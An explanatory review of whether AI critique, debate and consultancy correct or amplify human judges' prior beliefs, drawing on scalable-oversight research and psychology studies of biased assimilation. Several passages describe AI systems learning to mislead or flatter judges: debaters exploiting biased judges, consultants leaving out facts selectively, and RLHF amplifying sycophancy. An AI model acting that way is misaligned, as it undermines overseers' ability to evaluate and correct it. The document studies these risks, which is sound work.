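# Do AI-assisted evaluation schemes correct or amplify evaluators' prior beliefs?

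## How a prior belief enters a judgment, and what correction and amplification mean

AI-assisted evaluation uses AI systems to help someone judge an AI system's output. The help can be a written list of faults in an answer, an argument between two systems on opposite sides of a question, or advice from a single system. The evaluator, or judge, is the person who decides which answer is right, though in some experiments a weaker AI model does this instead. On a contested question, the judge usually holds a view before receiving any help. Good help would move a judge with a false view toward the truth, but help could also give that judge new reasons to keep the false view.

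### Why people judge AI output, and why they need help

Evaluators' judgments matter most when they are used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters share a mistake, the model learns to give answers that agree with it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

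People also judge AI output outside training. Testers decide whether a system is good enough to trust with a class of tasks. Fact-checkers and ordinary readers decide whether to believe a claim that an AI system defends. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of fact-checking in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asking participants to judge claims about COVID-19 after AI systems had argued over them.

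The judge may know less than the system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can still contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as steering a robotic gripper to pick up a block, and the system can imitate the demonstration. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy enough to judge, such as making a robot with awkward controls do a backflip. In still harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so something else has to point it out. That objection may also be mistaken, in which case somebody has to answer it.

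Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge the work of systems that know more than they do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say such methods are wanted because human feedback, if developers go on relying on it, has to stay accurate as AI passes expert level. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but also wrote more helpful criticism. That finding is part of the background to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which treats debate as a way of labelling answers for training, since an opponent may expose faults that a weaker judge would never find alone. The evidence about scalable oversight methods comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks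 from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using them in production.

### The forms of assistance

One invented claim can illustrate all the schemes: "Lowering the city's speed limit to 30 kilometres an hour cut serious road injuries." In this example the claim is true, and an AI system has answered that it is, because serious injuries fell by a quarter in the two years after the change. Two people judge the claim: Ruth, who thinks it is probably true, and Tom, who thinks it is probably false. The baseline that any scheme has to beat is for them to read the question and decide without help.

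A **critique** is a list of faults in an answer, written by an AI system. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The fault listed in the critique was that the summary didn't mention the video game the story was set in (the king was a Minecraft character). The evaluator still has to decide whether the fault is real and how much it matters. For the speed-limit answer, a critique might list the lack of a comparison with cities that kept the old limit. That complaint is fair, but the claim is still true. Ruth may read it as a gap someone should fill, and Tom as reason enough to reject the claim.

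In **debate**, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, both systems see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements before the judge names a winner. A win for one system is a loss for the other. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example about choosing a holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before that reply could have felt sure and been wrong. In the speed limit case, the first debater reports that injuries fell by 25 per cent in the city and by 8 per cent in similar cities that changed nothing. The second answers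 that a new bypass had drawn traffic away. The first replies that the bypass opened only after most of the fall had happened, so the disagreement is now about a date that Ruth and Tom can both look up.

In **consultancy**, one system argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, and the judge can question it. Usually, the assigned answer is correct in half of the cases. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and meant it to represent a worst case of human feedback training, in which a lone judge faces an expert with no duty to be honest. If the consultant is assigned "no", it will bring up the bypass and leave out the opening date. Ruth may press it on the point, but Tom has less reason to.

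In **open consultancy**, the system argues for the answer it prefers. If it has understood the road data it argues "yes", and if it has misread them it argues "no", possibly just as fluently. Kenton and colleagues studied this to learn whether a weak judge's approval would reinforce the mistakes a model already makes. They also tried open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given by itself and the other opposes it. Everyday use is close to open consultancy. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy, and outside the laboratory nobody randomly assigns the model a side.

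### How a belief meets evidence

A prior belief is what the evaluator thinks about a question, or about its general subject, before seeing any assistance. An evaluator can be right about the subject but wrong about the question. Rahman and colleagues note, for example, that someone who rightly believes masks protect against COVID-19 may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed their questions so that an evaluator's belief about the subject would predict their answer to the specific question. A person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, will be inclined to accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research and to reject the true statement that it restrained an existing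 market.

Earlier experimenters often deliberately excluded prior beliefs. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read, and in 91 per cent of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. Such a design shows how arguments affect judges who start out undecided, but not how they affect judges who have already made up their minds. More recent debate experiments have measured judges' beliefs beforehand.

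The standard account of how a belief ought to change is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, writes it as

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

The likelihood ratio, or weight of the evidence, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Ruth gives the speed-limit claim a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. Tom gives it 0.2, or 1 to 4. Both now see the comparison with other cities and judge that such figures are four times as likely if the lower limit worked than if it didn't. Ruth's odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Tom's rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50. They still disagree, but the gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.44.

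Suppose instead that Tom discounts the figures because the city published them and the city wanted the limit. He gives them a ratio of 1.2, so his odds rise from 0.25 to 0.30 and his probability ends at 0.23. Ruth again ends at 0.94. The gap is now 0.71, wider than at the start, although both moved toward the truth after reading the same page.

A widening gap between two groups' beliefs does not prove bias, because it can occur when nobody has distorted the evidence. Kahan shows this with six imaginary people. Three Democrats and three Republicans read a study on whether humans are warming the climate, and all six agree that it deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. Two of the Republicans had already read the study and included it in their starting beliefs, so they rightly give it no further weight. The third Republican starts at odds of 1 to 100, so his belief rises only from 1 per cent to 3.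 The Democrats' average belief rises from about 64 to 81 per cent, while the Republicans' average stays near 26.

### Prior, confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and deference

So when Tom remains doubtful after seeing good evidence, there are several explanations, and they call for different remedies.

He may have started from a different prior, perhaps because he has read about lower limits elsewhere that had no effect. If he gives the new figures their full weight of 4 and ends at 0.50, his reasoning is sound, and more evidence of the same quality will persuade him.

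In confirmation bias, a person's prior sets both the starting odds and the weight given to new evidence. Kahan's example is a person convinced that humans are not changing the climate, who learns that the US National Academy of Sciences disagrees and concludes that its members must lack expertise. This is compatible with Bayes' rule, which specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. But a person who reasons this way will keep failing to correct a mistake even when given valid evidence against it. Confirmation bias also affects what people look for and what they remember. A judge questioning a consultant chooses what to ask, so the bias can affect how the judge seeks, weighs and remembers evidence in a single session.

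Motivated reasoning has a different source, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes the usual distinction between accuracy goals (wanting to be right) and directional goals (wanting a certain answer), and argues that one person can have both at once. Tom might have a directional goal if he drives for a living and dreads the limit spreading. On political questions, Kahan stresses identity, arguing that people weigh evidence by whether accepting it would put them at odds with a group they belong to. Someone who does this could show motivated reasoning, but not confirmation bias, on an issue they had no earlier opinion about.

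An outside observer can't easily tell whether a partisan who dismisses an unwelcome study is protecting a wish or applying a prior, because people mostly want their existing beliefs to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues think some mixture of the two is likely. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) formalize the problem. Even an observer who knows a person's belief before and after seeing the evidence cannot say whether the change followed Bayes' rule without knowing how that person should have read the evidence. Tom's ratio of 1.2 might be correct if the city has a record of presenting its own policies too favorably.

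One way to avoid this problem is to change only how the conclusion would affect the person. Kahan describes an experiment in which people with strong pro-market views, who tended to doubt global warming, rated the evidence for it more highly after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that would not require limits on emissions. Their earlier beliefs about the climate could not explain the shift. For Tom, the equivalent would be learning that professional drivers will be exempt if the finding is favourable. If his 1.2 then rises toward 4, it was low because of what he wanted to be true.

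In deference, by contrast, the new belief comes from the machine. The judge accepts the AI system's answer because the system gave it, without checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, relate this to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to neglect signs that it is not. They also describe a strategy that can look like skilled oversight, in which people answer the questions they know and otherwise accept the model's answer. A person who knows half the answers, working with a model that is right on 80 per cent of the rest, would score 90 per cent this way, beating the unaided person and, quite possibly, the unaided model. This is sensible for someone who only wants answers, but useless for someone trying to find the model's errors, because they would accept every error on the questions they could not already answer.

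### Measuring correction and amplification

Correction is movement toward the truth by evaluators who began wrong, without an equal loss among those who began right. Both halves of that definition need a number. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong judgments that are right after assistance. The loss rate, *h*, is the share of initially right judgments that are wrong after it. Rahman and colleagues report the same two quantities under the names of beneficial and harmful update rates. If the share of judgments that are right at the start is *A*, then

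final accuracy = *A*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *A*)*c*.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for language models that revise their own answers, and it holds for any judge who answers twice. Suppose 60 of 100 judgments are right at first, so *A* is 0.6, and assistance corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Whether accuracy rises or falls then depends on the loss rate, the share of right judgments that become wrong.

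| Out of 100 judgments | Loss rate 0.10 | Loss rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 54 | 45 |
| Right before, wrong after | 6 | 15 |
| Wrong before, right after | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong before and after | 28 | 28 |
| Right after assistance | 66 | 57 |

Both schemes correct 12 errors, so reporting only those corrections would make them look equally good. But the scheme with the higher loss rate leaves judges less accurate than they would be without help. The break-even loss rate here is 0.20. It is lower for more accurate judges because they have more right answers to lose. At a starting accuracy of 0.9, the same correction rate lowers accuracy overall once the loss rate passes about 0.03.

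The two rates also tend to rise together. When Yang and colleagues told a model to look for errors in its answers, it corrected more wrong ones and abandoned more right ones. Telling it to be confident reduced both rates. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds by treating both rates as constant. On that assumption, accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + *h*) regardless of its starting value. This limit is 0.75 for the first scheme in the table and about 0.55 for the second. Human judges may not keep constant rates over a long exchange.

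These rates can mislead in two ways. First, some changes of mind are random. A judge who guesses afresh each time between two answers will "correct" half of all errors and lose half of all right answers without any help, so the rates are most informative alongside those of a comparison group. Second, judges can get excellent rates through pure deference. Judges who always adopt the answer of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will have a correction rate near 0.9 and a loss rate near 0.1, provided the model is equally accurate on the questions they had right and those they had wrong. In consultancy, with the adviser's side chosen by coin flip, both rates for the same judges would be 0.5.

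Amplification means that assistance strengthens evaluators' prior beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Ruth's move from 0.8 to 0.94 counts as amplification, even though it was a move toward the truth. Amplification does harm when it strengthens false beliefs, which an average over all judges can hide. A third measure is therefore the gap between belief groups, meaning how far apart people with opposing priors are before and after assistance. Researchers can measure this gap as a difference in belief or in accuracy, but the two are not interchangeable. On a mixed set of true and false claims, two groups can each be right 60 per cent of the time and still disagree about most of the claims. A narrowing gap is not necessarily an improvement, since a persuasive adviser on the wrong side can lead both groups to believe a falsehood.

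The remaining measure is confidence in wrong answers. Correction and loss rates count only judgments that switch between right and wrong. If a one-sided adviser lowers Tom's probability for the speed-limit claim from 0.2 to 0.05, he is wrong both before and after, so neither rate changes. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the arguments. Michael and colleagues built confidence into the judge's score, which was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Tom's score would fall by two points under that rule.

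## Three answers and the reasoning behind each

Researchers argued about how AI assistance would affect a judge's prior beliefs years before anyone measured it. Some expected it to correct those beliefs, because a judge who would never look for evidence against their own view can still recognise it when someone else presents it. Others expected it to amplify them, because an assistant that depends on a judge's approval will learn to say what that judge already likes to hear. A third answer is that assistance could have either effect on the same judge, depending on what the assistant knows and what the procedure requires. Some people take more than one of these answers seriously. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate proposal, later co-wrote an early warning that debate could make a biased judge worse.

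### Why assistance might correct

Irving and colleagues expect lying to be harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a false answer consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent has to find only one place where it fails.

One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can't count primes, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are four and two, so to reach seven she must inflate one of them, and she claims three for the upper half. Her opponent, Bob, disputes that count, so she splits the upper half, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two, and she claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one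 in 15 and 16. Bob disputes the last pair, so Alice has to name either 15 or 16 as a prime, and the judge can see that neither is. Each step halves the range, so about twenty steps would narrow a false count for the first million numbers to a single number. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no false count to dispute in either half.

Most questions don't divide so neatly, but Irving and colleagues think something similar can happen in ordinary argument. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point, every reply and every reply to a reply, which is too large for anyone to read. If both debaters are strong, each will follow the line it thinks most likely to win, so the single path they take is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go can't evaluate the moves but can count the final score, and the winner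 is probably the better player. In the mathematical idealisation, where the debaters play perfectly and the judge can check only simple steps, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The original proposal also doesn't assign either debater to lie. Each chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. They can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. If lies are easy to refute, a debater that lies will keep losing to its copy, and training should end with two debaters that tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

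The opponent helps a judge with a prior belief mainly by searching for evidence. Tom doubts that the lower speed limit cut injuries, so he has no particular reason to find out when the bypass opened. A debater that wins only if Tom changes his mind has a strong incentive to find the date and tell him, and Tom then only has to check it.

He might still refuse to accept it. The psychological case that he would accept it comes from the argumentative theory of reasoning. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that reasoning evolved mainly to let people exchange arguments. Speakers want to convince, so it makes sense for them to look for points in favour and ignore points against. Listeners need to avoid being misled, but if they rejected every unwelcome argument, they would lose much of what other people know. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect confirmation bias when people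 produce arguments and much less of it when they evaluate somebody else's.

They also expect people to be lazy in producing arguments, because waiting for an objection takes less effort than preparing for every possible one. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, describes a couple choosing between a flat in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Martin says that Brooklyn would shorten his commute. Sarah replies that it would lengthen hers, and he points out that she goes to work only twice a week. He could have prepared for her reply, but she might have made a dozen others instead. One-sidedness can even be efficient among people who disagree but share an interest in the right answer, since each person searches for the arguments on one side and the others test them. When groups work on logic puzzles, one member who has the right answer can usually convince the rest, a pattern psychologists call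 "truth wins".

The listener also doesn't have to trust the speaker. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, observe that a competent audience will find a mathematical proof just as convincing when it comes from a scoundrel. In a preliminary experiment they cite, people's trust in a source did not seem to affect how they rated its arguments. That would be useful in AI debate, where the judge has good reason to distrust at least one speaker.

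The theory is about human conversation, which debate only partly resembles. The debaters supply the one-sided arguments and the judge only has to evaluate them, which people supposedly do well. But the debaters have no shared interest in the truth, since each wants to win, and a judge who reads a finished transcript cannot reply. Mercier expects a strong argument to change a reader's mind even when the reader already has a firm opinion. If the argument is inconclusive, though, he expects the reader to invent objections that nobody is there to answer, so the argument has no effect or strengthens the original opinion.

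Mercier and Sperber use the same idea to explain why people find more faults in studies whose conclusions they dislike. Such readers already have an opinion, so they mostly produce arguments against the study, even though the experimenter asked them to evaluate it. This explanation defends the theory but weakens the case for correction, because a judge with a firm prior belief may do the same while reading a debate.

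### Why assistance might amplify

Irving and colleagues themselves raised the problem of biased judges. If a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the opponent's reply may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Following one path through the debate tree then fails, because the path ends in a statement the judge gets wrong.

Irving and Askell developed this worry in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) by describing two judges. Debate helps the first, who is biased but willing to adjust when someone points the bias out. The second happily accepts misleading evidence for a favoured conclusion and won't listen to objections to it. Since the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, they will learn to exploit the second judge.

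Suppose Tom judges thousands of debates about traffic policy and always dismisses figures a city has published about itself. A debater that cites city records for the date of the bypass will lose, even though the date is right. After enough losses, debaters will stop citing city records, even when their job is to correct him. Debaters arguing on his side will meanwhile learn which appeals to his suspicions win most reliably. By the end of training, Tom will hear better arguments for what he already thought and weaker ones against it, even if neither debater intends to deceive him.

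Irving and Askell write that "debate acts as an amplifier", adding to the reasoning of strong judges and to the errors of weak ones. They suggest, only as an intuition, that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails. The range of ability between clear success and clear failure might be wide, or the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even good judges fall below it on many.

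The argument holds even without an opponent. Irving and Askell point out that a model trained on raters' choices might have no standard of truth apart from what people say is the best answer. Mistakes that raters share do not cancel out the way their independent mistakes tend to. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists "idiosyncratic priors" among the sources of such systematic error, along with limited attention and moral blind spots.

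Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more agreeable. When a user hints at a belief, some of the answers the model might give before training endorse it and others don't. If the endorsing answers have the higher average reward, training will initially push the model toward endorsement. A modest average preference for agreement is enough to produce this push, even if no rater prefers flattery on every question.

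Recchia and colleagues add a route to amplification that doesn't depend on training and starts with the judge's belief about the model. A judge who knows that a model is usually right, and who has seen its answer, begins the check expecting the answer to be correct. Each claim in the answer that holds up makes the conclusion look safer, even if the mistake is elsewhere. Finding nothing that contradicts the answer seems to count in its favour too.

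Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but often weak evidence. Suppose the model is right three times in four, so the odds that its answer is right start at 3 to 1. Suppose also that the judge, a layperson researching contract law, would find a contradiction only one time in ten if the answer were wrong and never if it were right. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, and should raise the judge's probability that the answer is right from 75 per cent to 77. A judge who thinks "I looked, and nothing disagreed" may raise it much further, as participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment seem to have done even when the answer was wrong.

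Hiding the answer may not solve this, because a judge can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues call the result "implicit consultancy". Their example is a judge who must decide whether a powerful model's claim to share human goals is true. The judge already knows what the model's answer will be, has seen it answer many other questions correctly, and may work for an institution that would like the judge to conclude that the claim is true. These things affect the judge before any critique or debate begins.

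### Why it might depend on the assistant and the procedure

Irving and Askell's threshold depends mainly on the judge. In the third answer, the assistant and the rules matter more, so the same person with the same prior belief could benefit from one scheme and be harmed by another.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a precise version of this view. A critic helps only if it offers the judge a "usable advantage", which requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge to treat objections as claims to verify. If the critic is no better, its objections will be wrong about as often as the judge's own hunches, and the judge gains nothing by listening. Verification is possible when, for example, a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, because the judge can trace what the program does with that input. A judge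 who merely notes that the critic disagrees must choose between two opinions with little to go on except how well each is written and which one sounded right to begin with.

The critic in that work is also free to agree with the answer it reviews, so its choice to disagree is itself evidence of an error, provided the critic is competent. An opponent with an assigned side will object whether or not anything is wrong, so the judge can learn only from the content of its objections. The experiments used AI judges and problems in code and logic, where a program can check every answer. The same conditions may well matter for a human judge with opinions about vaccines or speed limits, but that is an extrapolation.

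The scheme also needs a way to keep the assistant accurate. Debaters often know things that the judge can't see, and Irving and colleagues require that any part of a hidden document or image a debater reveals be genuine. Without any such check, debate can't help the judge. Irving and Askell give the example of two debaters who have seen a coin land and a judge who hasn't. If one debater says heads and the other says tails, no argument can show the judge who is right.

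In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a practical version of the rule, in which debaters arguing about a story could show the judge certified quotations from it. A debater can still mislead the judge through selection or emphasis, so Michael relies on the opponent to expose the trick and on the judge to believe only debaters who argue in good faith. Neither safeguard helps much if the opponent is too weak to spot the trick, which is why Irving and colleagues want the two sides evenly matched. A lone adviser has no opponent, so its accuracy has to come from its training or from the judge's own checking.

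### Where the three answers part

The disagreement begins with how heavily people discount unwelcome evidence. Tom gave a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to figures that deserved 4. At that rate, he would need eight independent, equally strong pieces of evidence to reach even odds, while an unbiased reader with the same starting belief would need one. An assistant with enough good evidence could still correct him, though slowly. But if he finds so many faults in unwelcome evidence that he ends up surer of his own view, he is giving it a ratio below 1, and every further piece makes his error worse. The case for correction can therefore withstand heavy discounting of evidence, but almost none of this reversal.

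A related disagreement is whether an opposing voice reduces the bias or only gives the judge something to argue with. Irving and Askell suggest a test based on a well-known experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. If a debater had to argue openly against a candidate because of a name, or something inferred from it, the argument might look so plainly racist that some judges would abandon it. Exposing a bias in this way should work best when people are ashamed of it, so it should help less with views on immigration or the climate, which most people are not ashamed of.

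Even an unbiased judge could be persuaded by a fluent falsehood, so it also matters whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues asked whether the central claim of debate holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are far better than them at persuasion and deception. Kovařík and Carey built a formal model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), and the title implies that truth has an advantage only under some conditions.

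Contested questions may be hard for debate because their answers often rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are confident in this only when the pieces combine simply, such as by addition. Experiments can also overstate the honest debater's advantage. Irving and Askell warn that an honest debater may win only because the dishonest one has had little practice at lying.

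Some questions may have no true answer for a judge to move toward. Irving and Askell define the right answer to a question about values as the one a person would give in reflective equilibrium, with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases. They expect individuals and cultures to still disagree in that state. Whether serious injuries fell after the speed limit changed is a question of fact, but whether the fall was worth the slower journeys depends partly on how much a person minds them. Michael thinks that people could agree on reasonable standards for truthfulness, but that they want different things and are often wrong about what they want, so no single debater could serve them all. On questions like these, a judge who becomes more sure of their original view has not necessarily gone wrong.

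The last disagreement is about whether a procedure can make up for errors that judges keep making. Irving and colleagues list several remedies, including majority votes, extra weight for better judges, training, and not using debate on questions that people judge badly. A majority vote can help or hurt, depending on how often each judge is right. If three judges err independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, as might happen with a popular misconception, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers the figure further.

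Independence is also a strong assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this point about safety research, where human researchers share biases and AI researchers share training data. Someone who treats their findings as independent evidence could reach a badly mistaken overall conclusion even if every finding is correct. UK AISI has sketched a debate protocol that would tolerate some human errors without anyone knowing where they are, but it still requires assuming an upper limit on the share of errors.

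## How far people bend evidence to fit what they believe

Psychologists were studying how people treat unwelcome evidence long before anyone proposed AI debate. A famous 1979 experiment seemed to show that people discount such evidence and become surer of their original views after seeing it. Later researchers have repeatedly confirmed the discounting, but they have seldom found that people become surer.

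### The capital punishment experiment

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. They gave each student two invented studies that disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder. For each study, the students read a card with the result, then a longer account of the method and the objections to it. The students rated how well done and how convincing each study was, explained their ratings in writing, and reported how far their own views had moved.

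Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got very similar ratings.

| Average answer | 1979, in favour | 1979, against | Replication, in favour | Replication, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
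| Reported change of attitude after both | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better, a tendency known as biased assimilation. The opponents in 1979 thought poorly of both studies, but less so of the one that agreed with them. The experiment is famous for the result in the last row. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

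That row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows how far people thought they had moved. Lord and colleagues did not ask the students for their attitudes again to compare with their earlier answers. Someone who has just spent several minutes criticizing the other side's study may well feel more convinced without having changed position.

Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared people's reported changes in belief with their actual changes. He gave 662 students short summaries of two invented studies, one linking violent video games to aggression and one finding no link. Students who already believed in the link rated the supporting study 4.7 out of 7 and the other 3.2. Sceptics rated them about 3.4 and 4.2. Both groups then reported that they had become slightly surer of their original view. But when they answered the original question again, on a scale from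 −5 to 5, the groups had moved closer together, with believers falling from 2.42 to 2.02 and sceptics rising from −0.97 to −0.65.

Some of that narrowing may be a statistical artefact, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever they read in between. The correlations are harder to explain this way. The actual change in people's views was almost unrelated to the change they reported (a correlation of 0.02), and also almost unrelated to how differently they had rated the two studies.

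The older literature shows the same mismatch. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and it was associated with the attitude change people reported. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, did find that a few people moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence. They also point out that someone who moves from neutral to moderate may have just worked out what they think rather than hardened an existing view.

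Guess and Coppock also object that the 1979 experiment had no comparison group, since everyone read the same pair of studies. Even careful before-and-after measures therefore couldn't separate the effect of the evidence on the students' views from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the death penalty.

### Knowledge and skill with numbers

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, also distrusted self-reported change, but they suspected that polarization was real and that earlier experimenters had used material too dull to provoke it. They took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from the publications of political parties and groups such as the National Rifle Association. They measured attitudes with six questions before and after, first with 126 students at Stony Brook University and then with another 136.

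In one task, students saw a grid of 16 hidden arguments labelled by source and could open eight. Taber and Lodge told them to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to other students. The most politically knowledgeable third still took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from their own side. In the other task, everyone rated the same eight arguments, four on each side. Students with strong views or a lot of political knowledge rated the arguments for their own side higher and spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on the opposing ones. When asked to write down their thoughts, they commented more on the opposing arguments, and nearly all of those comments were hostile. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had also found that people spent longer scrutinising arguments they disagreed with, tried more often to refute them and rated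 them lower.

Unlike most researchers before them, Taber and Lodge also found polarization in the measured attitudes. A graph of later answers against earlier ones has a slope of 1 if nobody's answers change, and a slope above 1 if people at both ends become more extreme. Among the most knowledgeable students rating arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27. Students who had rated the arguments even-handedly showed no significant polarization.

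This is the best evidence that reading a balanced set of arguments can push people's views further apart, and a judge in an AI debate reads something fairly similar. But each slope comes from about 40 students, all at one university, and again there was no comparison group that read nothing. In the grid task, a student who opens six arguments from one side and two from the other has seen lopsided evidence, and would move toward the favoured side even after weighing every argument perfectly. That bias comes from choosing what to read, so it matters more for a judge who can decide what to ask a consultant than for one who reads both debaters in full.

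Recruiting more capable judges might increase bias if knowledgeable people are better at defending their beliefs. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this for numeracy, meaning skill with numbers, by comparing two explanations of public conflict over science. If the cause is poor knowledge and reasoning, the most numerate people should disagree least. If people instead use their reasoning to protect the views of their groups, the most numerate should be best at it and might disagree more.

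Participants had to draw a conclusion from a table of results that was easy to misread. Suppose, using invented figures, that crime fell in 90 of 120 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns and in 36 of 40 cities that did not. That is 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 90 per cent of those without one. A reader who compares only 90 with 36 will wrongly conclude that the ban worked. A numerate reader can work out the percentages, but has less reason to do so if the quick answer is the one they wanted.

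When the table was about a skin treatment, more numerate people interpreted it more accurately. When the same numbers were about gun control, answers became less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was wider among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people used their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when they disliked what the table first seemed to show.

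*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which repeated the experiment on a large scale with the analysis fixed in advance, did not reproduce the finding that numerate people are more prone to motivated reasoning. The original evidence was also narrow. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues observe that researchers had mostly tested the idea on American liberals and conservatives arguing about guns. The worry that abler judges will be more biased therefore now rests mainly on studies of political knowledge, such as Taber and Lodge's experiments. Those experiments compared students who already differed in knowledge. Because people who know a lot about politics differ from others in many other ways, something other than knowledge may explain the bias.

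### Facts that were supposed to backfire

In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. They called this the backfire effect. If corrections often had this effect, an honest AI debater could entrench people's mistakes just by stating the facts.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the mistaken belief, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They showed participants misleading statements by American politicians of both parties on 52 issues and tested whether a correction changed what participants believed. They chose polarized issues, where backfire should be most likely, but found it on none of the 52. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive*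 (2018), corrections moved beliefs significantly toward the facts on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives. People responded only slightly less when the correction embarrassed a politician of their own persuasion.

According to Poynter (2016), an earlier draft by Wood and Porter covered 36 issues and 8,100 people and found backfire on only one issue, Iraqi weapons, which was the subject of the original finding. The effect may have been specific to that question.

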